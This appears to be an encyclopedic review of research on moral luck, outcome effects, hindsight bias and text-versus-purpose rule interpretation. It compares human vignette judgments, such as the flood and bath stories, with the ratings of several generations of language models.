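# Language models' judgments of moral luck and rule violation compared with human intuitions

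## Moral luck, culpability and rules: the questions put to people and to models

Psychologists use vignettes to study how people assign blame and decide whether someone has broken a rule. A vignette is a short story, followed by fixed questions, whose versions differ in one or a few respects. Since 2023, researchers have given many of the same vignettes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared their answers with people's.

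One of the best-known stories is about drink-driving. In the version that opens Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Sally drinks too much at a bar and drives home. A child stumbles in front of her car and dies. John has drunk just as much and drives home without incident. Philosophers expect most people to blame Sally more than John, and in experiments where each participant reads about only one such person, participants do judge the one whose act ends badly more harshly. But Sally did nothing that John did not do, and she had no control over where the child was. Many people also hold that nobody is to blame for what they could not control. The puzzle is that these two judgments conflict, though both seem right. In four earlier surveys that Kneer and Machery list, between 63% and 90% of participants said, when asked in the abstract, that luck of this kind should make no moral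 difference.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" and expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms. His example was a fictionalised Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great painter. We judge him differently depending on whether he does. Thomas Nagel replied to Williams, and his *Moral Luck* (1979) gave the usual definition, on which moral luck occurs when a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we still judge him for it. Luck in how things turn out, the kind that separates Sally from John, is now called resultant luck. Nagel also described a drunk driver who swerves on to the sidewalk and can count himself morally lucky if no one is walking there. For negligence and failed attempts,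 he suggested a rough formula that multiplies the fault in the agent's mind by the seriousness of the outcome to give overall culpability. Sally and John would then differ greatly in culpability despite having the same mental fault, because their outcomes were so different.

In psychology, an outcome effect is a difference in judgment that comes only from how the story ends. Psychologists can measure this effect without deciding whether it is a mistake.

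### Fault and harm in law

Lawyers who have to settle such cases start from the agent's state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, a person is guilty of an offence only if he acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently (one section of exceptions aside). H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a page in an online casebook, explains that these are listed from most to least culpable. Acting purposely, the plainest sense of intention, means having the harm as one's aim, and acting knowingly means being practically certain that it will follow. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. For example, a driver is reckless if he thinks he could hit somebody and carries on, but negligent if the thought never occurs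 to him when it should have.

The grade affects the sentence. In the Code's homicide provisions, which H2O reprints, manslaughter (which includes reckless killing) is a second-degree felony and negligent homicide is a third-degree felony. The grade also matters for the experiments. If one participant reads about Sally and concludes that she must have known the danger, while another reads about John and assumes that he never thought about it, the first participant has a reason to blame Sally more that concerns her state of mind rather than the child. Experimenters therefore often ask how likely the harm was and what the agent knew, alongside the question about blame.

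Courts often consider the outcome as well as the person's state of mind, and punish the same risk more heavily when it causes harm. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* makes it a misdemeanor of the second degree to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is injured. (Misdemeanors are the less serious of the two main classes of crime in American law.) Similarly, Nagel points out that attempted murder carries a lighter penalty than murder, even when the intended victim survived only because of a bullet-proof vest or a bird that flew into the path of the bullet.

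Outcomes can even matter more than intentions. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) imagine two brothers in Massachusetts, both poor shots. Jon aims at a rival's heart and misses. Matt means only to frighten the man by shooting over his shoulder, but kills him. Under the law when they wrote, Jon could expect roughly five to ten years for attempted murder and Matt a mandatory life sentence for second-degree murder.

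Their experiment tested whether ordinary people punish in a similar way. One player split $10 with another by choosing one of three dice to roll. Each die favoured a different split (selfish, fair or generous), but any die could produce any of the three, so the choice showed the player's intention while the result depended partly on luck. The second player could then raise or lower the first player's payoff by up to $9. Of 30 people in that role, 11 responded to the result alone, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and five gave the same response every time. Nobody responded to intention alone. On average, a selfish result cost the first player $4.29 compared with a fair one, while a selfish choice of die cost only $1.47 compared with a fair choice. Not all of the $4.29 was punishment, because a selfish result still cost $2.17 when the first player had to roll a single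 die with even odds and so had no control. Presumably people were evening out the money in that case. Holding players to account for accidents would therefore explain about half of the effect.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why criminals should be punished less when they cause no harm only by accident, since they may be just as dangerous and just as wicked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes, for at least some offences. But some philosophers object, as *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* (2023) reports, that luck affects everything we do, so excluding it would leave us responsible for almost nothing.

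### What counts as breaking a rule

Hart also took part in the dispute behind the second group of vignettes, which are about rules. The question in these is whether somebody broke the rule, which need not involve blame.

Suppose a man who wants to keep his flat clean hangs a "no shoes in the house" sign on the front door, and four visitors arrive. The text of the rule is what the sign literally forbids, which is wearing shoes inside. Its purpose is his goal in making it, which is a clean floor.

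| Visitor | Goes against the text? | Goes against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Clean bare feet | No | No |
| Brand-new shoes, never worn outdoors | Yes | No |
| Bare feet covered in mud | No | Yes |

Judging by the rule's text or by its purpose gives the same answer for the dirty boots and the clean bare feet, but different answers for the new shoes and the muddy feet. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer called a case like the new shoes overinclusion, because the text covers conduct that does no damage to the purpose, and a case like the muddy feet underinclusion, because the text leaves out conduct that does. Such mismatches are hard to avoid because a rule usually forbids a type of action on the grounds that actions of that type tend to cause some harm. Particular actions of that type can still be harmless, and actions of other types can be harmful.

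In 1958 Hart and Lon Fuller argued about this in the *Harvard Law Review*, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of settled meaning. People may argue about bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, but an ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, and one can see that the rule forbids it without any moral reasoning. Fuller replied with the example of a fully working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but Fuller thought it obvious that the rule does not keep it out. He concluded that we rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look easy, including that of the car.

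Two positions on interpretation developed around this disagreement. Textualism gives priority to a rule's text, and purposivism to its purpose. Textualists can argue that applying the words is quicker, and that people who disagree about what is good can still agree on what a sentence forbids and plan their lives around it. Purposivists can cite the example of the truck. Each position yields a prediction that experimenters can test. People who think as textualists should say that the visitor in new shoes broke the rule and the visitor with muddy feet did not, while people who think as purposivists should say the opposite.

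### How a model becomes a participant

Almost every comparison between models and people follows the same basic procedure, which *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail. The researchers repeated eight vignette studies with four models from that year: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b.

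The researchers first gave the model a system instruction, a message that governs its later responses. In it, they told the model that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales, and that it should return a number within the question's range (for example, from 1 for "completely disagree" to 7 for "completely agree") without explaining its reasoning. They then presented the vignette and the questions in the same wording that people had seen. After the model returned its number, they cleared the history and started again. Each fresh series of answers is a run, which the analysis treats as one participant. Most of the eight studies used 100 runs per model.

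If the original study showed each participant one version of a story (a between-subjects design), each run of the model also got one version. If participants saw several versions (a within-subjects design), the researchers gave the model a record of its earlier questions and answers, much as a person would remember them. Where people had answered a batch of questions on a single screen, the model returned a list of numbers.

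Repeating a question a hundred times is useful only if the answers vary, and how much a model's answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. Almeida and colleagues knew from earlier work that OpenAI's models varied very little at the default temperature of 1, so they raised GPT-4's to 1.2 on a scale that runs to 2. They set the other three models to 0.85 or 0.95 on scales that run to 1. They chose these values after a small number of trials, and they warn that a given temperature does not seem to have the same effect in different models. The spread of a model's answers therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of setting, unlike the spread in a human sample.

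Some models also failed to answer in the required format. One of the eight studies asked whether a deception was forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Llama 2 wrote prose instead of picking an option and gave too few usable answers to include. Claude 2.1 did the same in 73% of its answers. Gemini Pro gave a valid answer 67% of the time and GPT-4 every time. The comparison with people therefore includes only two of the four models.

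Almeida and colleagues used three stories, each in three versions. In one story, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that he has just been killed. In the first version the doctor is busy and does not want to spend time comforting her, and in the second he wants her last hour to be peaceful. In the third, the woman is recovering from a heart attack, her son has only broken his leg, and her sister knows that the slightest upset would kill her. They scored "forbidden" as 0, "permissible" as 1 and "obligatory" as 2, and averaged the answers for each of the nine texts, separately for people and for each model.

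A condition-mean correlation is the correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer across the versions of a story. It is 1 when the averages have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. It was 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for Gemini Pro, although the Gemini Pro figure is imprecise because there were only nine texts to compare (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.96). The correlation compares only averages, so it doesn't show how much individual answers varied. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run for six of the nine texts, whereas between 10% and 40% of the human answers to each text differed from the one the experimenters expected.

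Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they spread. Suppose the unlucky driver gets, on average, one point more blame than the lucky one on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is two points, d is 0.5, a moderate effect. If it is a quarter of a point, d is 4. A model whose answers hardly vary can therefore show a very large effect even when the gap between its average ratings is no larger than the gap between people's.

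A comparison using these tools can come out in three ways. First, the model may match people, showing the same effects at about the same size. This might be expected because models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If models did match people, what psychologists know about human judgment would also apply to models. Some researchers have proposed using models in place of human participants.

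Or the model may show the same effects at a different strength, so that Sally still fares worse than John but by a much wider or narrower margin. Almeida and colleagues often found larger effects in models than in humans, in part because the models' answers varied less. They took this as a reason for caution about replacing human participants with models.

The remaining possibility is that a model's judgments follow a different pattern from people's. It might give Sally and John identical ratings where human participants do not, or excuse the new shoes and condemn the muddy feet where people do the reverse. Theories of human judgment would then predict that model's judgments poorly, and perhaps other models' too, since Almeida and colleagues leave open whether models differ from people in the same way or each in its own way. Such a difference need not be an error, because most people, when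 asked in the abstract, say the two drivers should be rated alike.

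## The same careless act with a good or a bad ending

Kneer and Machery opened with drunk drivers, but the stories in their experiments are about more ordinary carelessness. In one, Anna is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes that he will wait there, and is gone for five minutes. She comes back to find that he has drowned. Beth does the same thing with the same belief, but when she comes back, her son is still standing where she left him.

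In the first experiment, 196 people in the United States read about one of the two mothers. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was, how impermissible her action was and how much punishment she deserved. Anna got harsher ratings. The outcome effect was d = 0.44 for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. For permissibility it was 0.26 and not statistically significant, so chance alone could fairly easily have produced a gap that large.

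A story about a toymaker gave similar results. John switches to a foreign paint supplier that has had trouble with lead. He believes the company has solved the problem and doesn't test the paint. The paint does contain lead, and three children who play with his puppets die. Frank makes the same choice, but his paint contains no lead. Among 254 people who read about one of the two men, the effect of the outcome was 0.36 for wrongness, 0.33 for blame and 1.07 for punishment.

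### When people see both endings

The gap between Anna and Beth narrowed when the same 95 participants read about both. The effect on blame fell from 0.39 to 0.24 and the effect on punishment from 0.79 to 0.47. Even these smaller averages overstate the effect for the typical participant, because 87% blamed the two mothers equally and 64% gave them equal punishment. In the toymaker story, 83% of 320 participants blamed the two men equally and 55% gave them equal punishment. The remaining effect on blame therefore came from the 13% to 17% of participants who rated the two agents differently.

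Kneer and Machery also asked people to compare the two agents directly. Of 89 participants, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment. In a further version, 140 people read about a single toymaker and imagined two endings for him, so no unstated difference between two agents could affect their answers. The pattern was the same, with most people blaming him equally under either ending.

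The wording of the question may matter here. Fiery Cushman, one of the researchers behind the dice experiment, had earlier found that blame depends heavily on outcomes, much as punishment does. His questions used the word "blame", whereas these used "blameworthy". Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings from several researchers which suggest that outcomes affect judgments of "blame" more than judgments of how "blameworthy" someone is.

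### Six questions about a flood

The story that researchers later gave to language models comes from Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. Ms Russel grows strawberries and houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood precautions before and turned out not to need them. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers' houses instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low all season and the pickers are glad to have the kitchens. In the bad ending, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses within hours. Several pickers are severely injured, and one worker and his two children die trapped inside.

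Participants then answered six questions, always in the same order. The table shows the difference the ending made to each answer, first for 169 people who read the whole story before answering, and then for 175 people who estimated the probabilities before they learned the ending.

| Measure | What participants rated | Effect of the ending (d) | Effect after an advance estimate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
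| Objective probability | How likely a flood was this year, from an objective point of view | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subjective probability | Whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood (reversed for scoring) | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Recklessness | Whether she was aware of a substantial risk | 0.33 | 0.12, not significant |
| Negligence | Whether she should have been aware of one | 0.61 | 0.46 |
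| Blame | How blameworthy she is for not installing the flood protection | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Punishment | How much punishment she deserves for it | 1.18 | 0.83 |

The probability questions used a scale from 0 to 100, and the others used a scale from 1 to 7. The questions about recklessness and negligence include only part of the legal definitions, because they cover awareness of the risk but not whether taking it was justified. They do separate what Ms Russel knew from what she should have known, which matters for the models' answers.

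People who read about the flood also rated it as more likely. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to rate an outcome as more probable or foreseeable after learning that it happened. Kneer and Skoczeń tried to prevent it by asking for an estimate in advance, since someone who has just written down that a flood is unlikely might stick to that after reading about the downpour. The effects were somewhat smaller in this version, but the difference could have been due to chance.

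Showing people both endings together worked better. A further 84 people read about two farm owners, Ms Russel and Ms Miller, one with each ending. Ratings of objective probability no longer differed significantly between the two women, and the differences in subjective probability, recklessness and negligence were small. The effect on blame fell to 0.49 and the effect on punishment to 0.63. On every measure except punishment, more than 60% of participants gave both women the same rating; for punishment, 49% did. The figures for probability are probably too low, because the online slider was hard to set exactly. If answers within five points count as equal, about 80% rated the two probabilities alike.

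Having people think about the ending that did not happen also reduced the ending's effect on their judgments. In an experiment with 321 participants, some read both possible endings for Ms Russel and then learned which had occurred. For them, the ending made no significant difference to judgments of either kind of probability, of recklessness or of negligence. Its effect on punishment was 0.44, compared with 1.22 among participants who read a single ending, and its effect on blame was 0.48, compared with 0.94.

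Most of these results held for a second story. A man is testing a recently repaired car on a usually deserted highway and speeds through an intersection, where he either meets nobody or hits another car and injures the driver. When participants saw both endings, 86% blamed him equally in both cases, but only 48% gave him equal punishment. All participants in these experiments were recruited through an online labour market and restricted to the United States, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

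Jurors see only one ending. They know that somebody drowned before they consider whether anybody should have foreseen it. To decide whether someone was negligent, they must judge how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person at the time, and the experiments in which each participant saw only one ending suggest that this is difficult to judge afterwards.

### From a bad ending to blame

People may judge the same five minutes in the next room more harshly after a death because harm itself adds to blame. Or, knowing how the story ended, they may assume that Anna also sensed the danger, and so blame her for a worse state of mind. Kneer and Machery proposed instead that a bad ending makes the accident seem more likely to have happened. On their account, people then think Anna should have realised it could happen, so they see her as more negligent and blame her more.

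They tested these explanations on the bath story with 566 people, each of whom read one ending. After judging either the wrongness of the act or the punishment it deserved, participants rated what the mother knew, what she believed and what she should have believed. Average agreement that she knew an accident was likely was not significantly higher among those who read about the drowning (3.38 out of 7) than among those who read that the boy was fine (3.14). But those who read about the drowning agreed more strongly that she *should* have believed it (5.72 compared with 5.18), and they put the probability of an accident higher (59% compared with 47%).

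This is evidence against the idea that people think the unlucky mother knew more than the lucky one. Kneer and Machery used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, to test whether the other answers could explain the harsher judgments. In the toymaker story, the ending had no significant effect on blame or wrongness once the analysis controlled for perceived probability and negligence, and the ending affected judgments of negligence through perceived probability. In the bath story, negligence explained only part of the ending's effect on wrongness.

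The toymaker story is a less clean test than the bath story. Anna's and Beth's situations are identical until after they leave the room, but John's paint already contained lead when he bought it and Frank's did not. A participant who rates lead as more probable in John's case might be reasoning about the paint rather than showing hindsight bias. That could explain why the effect on probability was larger for the paint (0.77) than for the bath (0.41).

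In the flood story, Kneer and Skoczeń found that the ending affected blame mainly by changing judgments of subjective probability, which in turn changed judgments of negligence. People who read about the flood thought Ms Russel had weaker grounds for expecting a dry year, so they were more inclined to say that she should have known better, and they blamed her more. For punishment, probability and negligence explained only about a third of the ending's effect, and the rest appeared to be a direct response to the deaths.

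A well-known weakness of mediation analysis is that it relies on ratings the experimenters measured but did not manipulate. A participant who blames Ms Russel as soon as he reads about the dead children may then justify the blame by rating the flood as likely, and his answers would fit the proposed chain just as well. Asking the probability questions first does not help much, because he already knew the ending.

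A better test is to fix the probability and see whether the ending still affects the other judgments. Kneer and Skoczeń did this by adding a court case to the story, in which an expert witness states that the chance of a flood that year was 5%. Among 169 participants, the ending then had no significant effect on judgments of recklessness (d = 0.03), negligence (d = 0.28) or either kind of probability. The effects on blame (d = 0.38) and punishment (d = 0.63) were about half as large as without the expert.

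This is good evidence that perceived probability drives much of the effect. It also shows that perceived probability doesn't explain all of it, because a direct effect on blame remained here, whereas the mediation analysis had found no significant one. Some of that direct effect may still be hindsight bias, since more than half of the participants gave an objective probability above the 5% they had just read. The rest would be people blaming Ms Russel more simply because somebody died.

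### The flood story with four models from 2023

Almeida and colleagues used the flood story in two of their eight studies, one with a single ending per run and one with both endings. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results describe one past generation of models, not current systems.

For the single-ending study, the researchers followed the version with an advance estimate. Each model first rated the two probabilities without knowing the ending. It then received its ratings, one of the endings and the six questions. The researchers asked for 100 runs per model, but many produced too many numbers, too few or none. The correlations in the table below compare the average answers of people and models across twelve points, one for each question under each ending.

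| Model | Valid runs, one ending | Correlation with people | Valid runs, both endings | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99 | 0.84 | 99 | 0.96 |
| Claude 2.1 | 77 | 0.75 | 86 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 | 54 | 0.71 | 90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini Pro | 28 | 0.44, not significant | 27 | 0.95 |

When only one ending was shown, the largest effect in people was 0.83, for punishment. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed significant effects on all six measures, and Gemini Pro on two. These significant effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, so even the smallest was larger than the 1.18 effect on punishment among people who were not first asked for an estimate. The largest difference between people and a model was in subjective probability, where the effect was 0.49 for people and 5.97 for Claude 2.1.

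The models' answers varied less than people's, which explains part of the twelvefold difference in d. The models' standard deviation averaged 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people, and this alone would nearly double d. Lower variation could explain more of the difference if Claude's answers varied less than the average for the four models.

Some models also differed from people on recklessness. In this version of the experiment, people who read about the flood did not rate Ms Russel as significantly more reckless. They thought that she should have been aware of the danger, but not that she had been. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 all rated her as significantly more aware of it when the flood came, and Claude's effect was 5.21. In both endings, though, she believes there will be no flood. Recklessness is a more serious fault than negligence, so these models judged her fault to be more serious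 because of a flood she did not expect. Almeida and colleagues describe most of the models as showing the same pattern of significant effects as people in this study, but the human result for recklessness was different.

Two of the four sets of answers need particular caution. The two groups of Llama runs already differed significantly in their estimates before the model had received either ending (d = 0.60). The story was the same for both groups at that stage, so the difference must be due to chance or a fault in the procedure, and the same cause may explain part of Llama's later difference in probability.

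Gemini Pro produced only 28 valid runs, divided between two endings, and the researchers suspect that it may not have been answering the questions properly. The bad ending strongly raised its ratings of objective probability (3.00) and subjective probability (2.70) but had no significant effect on its ratings of recklessness, negligence, blame or punishment. This seems odd, because thinking a flood more likely leads people to see Ms Russel as more negligent and more blameworthy.

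### The same models with both endings

The second study presented both endings in each run and asked for twelve ratings, six for each farm owner. Here the four models responded differently from one another.

GPT-4 rated the two women about equally on objective probability, subjective probability, recklessness and negligence, with no significant differences. It still gave significantly more blame and more punishment to the owner whose workers died.

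GPT-4 gave an objective probability of 50% for both women in all 99 valid runs. Almeida and colleagues count this as an example of the "correct-answer effect", a model's tendency to give nearly the same answer in every run to a question on which people disagree. Because its answer was the same for both women, GPT-4 showed no hindsight bias on this question. But 50 is also the midpoint of the scale, and the experiment cannot distinguish an estimate that a flood was as likely as not from a default answer given with no basis for an estimate.

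Gemini Pro had 27 valid runs this time and showed no significant difference on any of the six measures. A sample this small could miss an effect as large as the one people showed for blame.

Claude 2.1 rated objective probability about equally for the two women (d = 0.22, not significant). The outcome's effects on its ratings of subjective probability, recklessness and negligence fell from well above 5 to between 1.73 and 1.92. These effects also fell in people, but Claude 2.1's remained several times larger. The outcome's effect on its blame ratings rose from 4.47 to 6.37, and the effect on its punishment ratings rose from 2.86 to 5.62, whereas both effects fell in people.

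Showing Llama 2 both endings increased the effect on every measure except subjective probability. The effects on the other five measures ranged from 3.32 to 6.01. These five included objective probability, on which people no longer showed a significant difference.

The study with both endings also differed from the other in having no advance estimates. This probably matters little for people, since the estimates had made no significant difference, but whether it matters for the models is unknown. The ending had a larger effect on Claude's judgments of blame in the study with both endings. The obvious explanation is the presence of the second farm owner, but Almeida and colleagues did not run the version that would confirm this, with one ending and no advance estimate.

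### If a person had answered this way

The typical person in the side-by-side experiments thought the two owners had run the same risk, were equally careless and were equally blameworthy, but was about as likely as not to punish them differently. These views are consistent because punishment can serve purposes besides marking fault, such as deterring others. A person can therefore punish the fatal case more heavily without thinking worse of the woman responsible.

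With both stories in view, GPT-4 rated the flood as equally likely for the two women and neither woman as more negligent, but it still assigned more blame to the woman in whose story people died. A person who answered this way would believe in resultant moral luck. Hindsight bias would not explain his answers, since he rated the risks as equal. Philosophers expected most people to judge the two agents this way, but only a minority of human participants did. When GPT-4 saw only one ending, its ratings of risk and negligence did depend on the outcome. In a person, we would say that comparing the stories had corrected his view of the risk and left a conviction that harm matters in itself.

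Gemini's answers fit the view that luck should make no difference, even to punishment. That view is stricter than the one held by about half the human participants, but attributing any view to this model is risky with so few valid runs.

Claude's pattern is harder to explain. Its answers imply that a flood was objectively no more likely in one case than in the other, but that the unlucky owner had weaker reasons to expect a dry season and was more aware of the danger. Yet the two women have the same information and the same belief, and only the weather differs. One possible explanation is that the judgment of guilt comes first and a state of mind is then filled in to match. Mediation analysis could not rule this out for people, and it fits Claude's side-by-side answers better than it fits theirs.

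When the stories are side by side, it is plain that they differ only in the ending. A person who then gave Llama's answers, with an even bigger difference in how likely the flood was, would seem to have missed the point of the comparison or to have thought he was meant to find contrasts. Either he believes that a flood's occurrence shows it was likely all along, or he is giving different numbers because the stories are different, and we could ask him which.

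The researchers asked the models only for numerical ratings, not reasons, and did not analyse whether the ending changed a model's blame ratings by changing its probability ratings. We therefore don't know whether any of these models link probability to blame in this way. Two results suggest that not all of them do. In Gemini's single-ending answers, the ending had a large effect on probability but no significant effect on blame, and in GPT-4's side-by-side answers it had an effect on blame but none on probability.

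### Why the correlations were high anyway

All four models correlated with people at 0.82 or above in the study with both endings, even though some responded to the endings differently from people. Gemini Pro, with a correlation of 0.95, showed no significant effect of the ending on any measure, and Llama 2, at 0.82, had five effects above 3.

This can happen because the twelve averages differ mostly by question. People might agree fairly strongly that Ms Russel should have known about the risk and still think she deserves little punishment, whichever ending they read. A model that also gives high ratings for negligence and low ones for punishment will correlate well with them, even if the ending doesn't affect its ratings. Here is an invented example with two questions.

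| | Negligence, no flood | Negligence, flood | Punishment, no flood | Punishment, flood | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | |
| Model A | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Model B | 4.5 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

Model A's judgments do not change with the ending. The ending shifts Model B's punishment judgments twice as much as people's, and its negligence judgments more than three times as much. The two models' judgments have almost the same correlation with people's.

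The mix of scales may have inflated the reported correlations further. For the study with both endings, Almeida and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 9.99 for the human answers. On a scale from 1 to 7 a standard deviation can hardly exceed 3, so this average must include the probability questions on their original scale of 0 to 100. If the correlations used the same unconverted numbers, four of the twelve averages were probably in double digits and the other eight were all 7 or lower. Any model that kept to the scales would then look very similar to people, however it judged the flood. In the single-ending study, the standard deviations are small enough to suggest that the researchers converted all answers to a seven-point scale, and the correlations were lower for every model.

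The effect sizes do not have this problem, because each d compares answers to one question on one scale. A better way to test whether a model responds to luck as people do is to compare the gap between its answers for the two endings with the human gap on the same question. For Claude 2.1, the effect on blame was 6.37, compared with 0.49 for people, although its answers had a correlation of 0.86 with theirs in the same study.

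## Risk estimates, blame and penalties in later models

When an action ends badly, people think the harm was more likely to happen, so they see the agent as more careless and assign more blame and punishment. Four separate studies, using different stories, have since examined parts of this process in newer models. Two examine risk estimates, one examines blame and one examines penalties. Unlike the flood story, none of them varies luck alone and asks how blameworthy the agent was, so they leave open whether newer models blame the unlucky more.

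### Hindsight bias without an earlier estimate

Researchers can test a language model for hindsight bias by asking it to estimate the chance of an event in separate conversations, with and without the outcome, and comparing the answers. One test for people relies on memory instead. They estimate the chance of an event, learn what happened, and later try to recall their estimate. They show the bias if they remember it as closer to the outcome than it was. This test doesn't work with a model because the model can copy the estimate if it is still in the conversation, and has nothing to recall if the history has been cleared.

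Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used separate conversations to test 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote control and treatment versions of a decision task, which differ in the feature that should produce the bias. GPT-4o then filled in the details to fit 200 management scenarios, such as a pharmaceutical manager deciding whether to go ahead with a Phase 3 trial. Five tests per scenario gave 1,000 tests of hindsight bias for each model.

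The score for each test runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the usual human direction. It is usually calculated as the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. A rise from 40% to 60% would score 0.33, and a rise from 10% to 30% would score 0.67, though both are rises of 20 points, so the scores can't be compared with the Cohen's d values from the flood story.

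The average score for hindsight bias was 0.33, and all 20 models had positive averages. A program that picked answers at random averaged 0.01. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.53, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2 had the lowest, 0.12, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all its tests, so its low score probably doesn't reflect good judgment. Across the 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size or general ability and how biased it was.

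### Reconstructing a forecast after the event

Once someone knows the outcome, a question about its likelihood can be read in two ways. A man who knows that the river flooded might answer "How likely was a flood this year?" with 100% because there was one, without being wrong about how likely it looked beforehand. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) separated these readings, using 90 everyday situations from a public collection of questions about causes and effects. Each situation had two possible outcomes, and the experiment presented each in turn as the one that happened.

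| Version | What the model learns | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The situation only | How likely the outcome is |
| Plain reconstruction | The situation and the outcome | What it would have predicted beforehand |
| Reconstruction with an instruction | The same, and that it should set the outcome aside | What it would have predicted "from the situation alone" |
| Confirmation | The situation and the outcome | The foresight question again, to which the answer should now be 100% |

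Jurors in a negligence case face something close to the third version.

Hindsight bias would push the reconstructed estimates above the foresight estimates. Jhang tested for this in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at a low and a high setting. When told to set the outcome aside, the models gave reconstructed estimates that were lower than their foresight estimates in all four cases. The lower statistical bounds on the average drop were 1.23 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.84 for Sonnet, 0.29 for Flash at the low setting and 2.42 at the high setting. Jhang had planned to test only for a rise, so these drops are descriptive rather than confirmed findings.

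Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points and those of Flash at the high setting by 0.85. Jhang did not confirm an effect in the other two cases. Both rises were smaller than the five points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest. Because both models' estimates with the instruction were below their foresight estimates, Flash at the high setting still gave lower estimates without it than in foresight, on average, and Sonnet's can have been only about two points higher. People's estimates of the chance of an accident in the bath story differed by 12 points, but that is the difference between two endings, while the foresight comparison is between a story with an ending and one without.

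The two studies conflict. Every model that Malberg and colleagues tested showed hindsight bias, while the newer models in the other study showed little or none. Both studies included models from Google's Flash line, which went from the highest score of the 20 to a small effect in the opposite direction. Newer models may be better at disregarding an outcome, but the studies also used different stories, questions and scores, and no model was in both, so the change could come from any of these. Jhang adds that the public stories may have been in the models' training data, and that the wording of the reconstruction question or noise in the foresight estimates could have produced the drops.

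The form of the answer also mattered. Jhang's main aim was to test whether a model becomes less biased if it gives five weighted estimates, which a program then averages, instead of a single number. For Flash at the high setting, this change raised the reconstructed estimates by 4.53 points relative to foresight, far more than removing the instruction did. It made the confirmation answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worse by 10.68 points, moving them further from 100% for events the model had just learned had happened. In Sonnet, it improved the confirmation answers by 4.19 points.

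A bad outcome leads people to assign more blame mainly by making them think the risk was higher. If newer models do keep their risk estimates steady after a bad outcome, this effect would be weak in them. Harm could still raise blame directly, as it seemed to when GPT-4 saw both farm owners in the flood story. Neither hindsight study asked the models to assign blame.

### Anger and blame

People may also blame an unlucky agent more because a death makes them angry. Psychologists have found that anger raises blame and punishment even when its source is unrelated to the case, and that the effect weakens when people expect to have to justify their judgment. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for the same effect in models. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, mostly in small versions with four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable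 numbers inside a model).

The researchers induced anger either by prompting the model to simulate the feeling or by adding a pattern associated with anger directly to its internal activations while it produced its answer. The model read a short legal case and rated, on a five-point scale, its agreement that the person should be blamed or that the punishment should be severe. The researchers presented the options in both orders in case the order affected the answers.

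Many newer models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. With this mode on, changing the activations tended to raise both blame and recommended punishment, as anger does in people. With it off, the effect shrank or disappeared, and in some models it reversed. The Olmo 3 models responded weakly or inconsistently to the angry prompt but strongly to the change in activations. For Olmo, the researchers compared two separately trained models, one that reasons and one that doesn't, so the difference between them may not come from reasoning alone.

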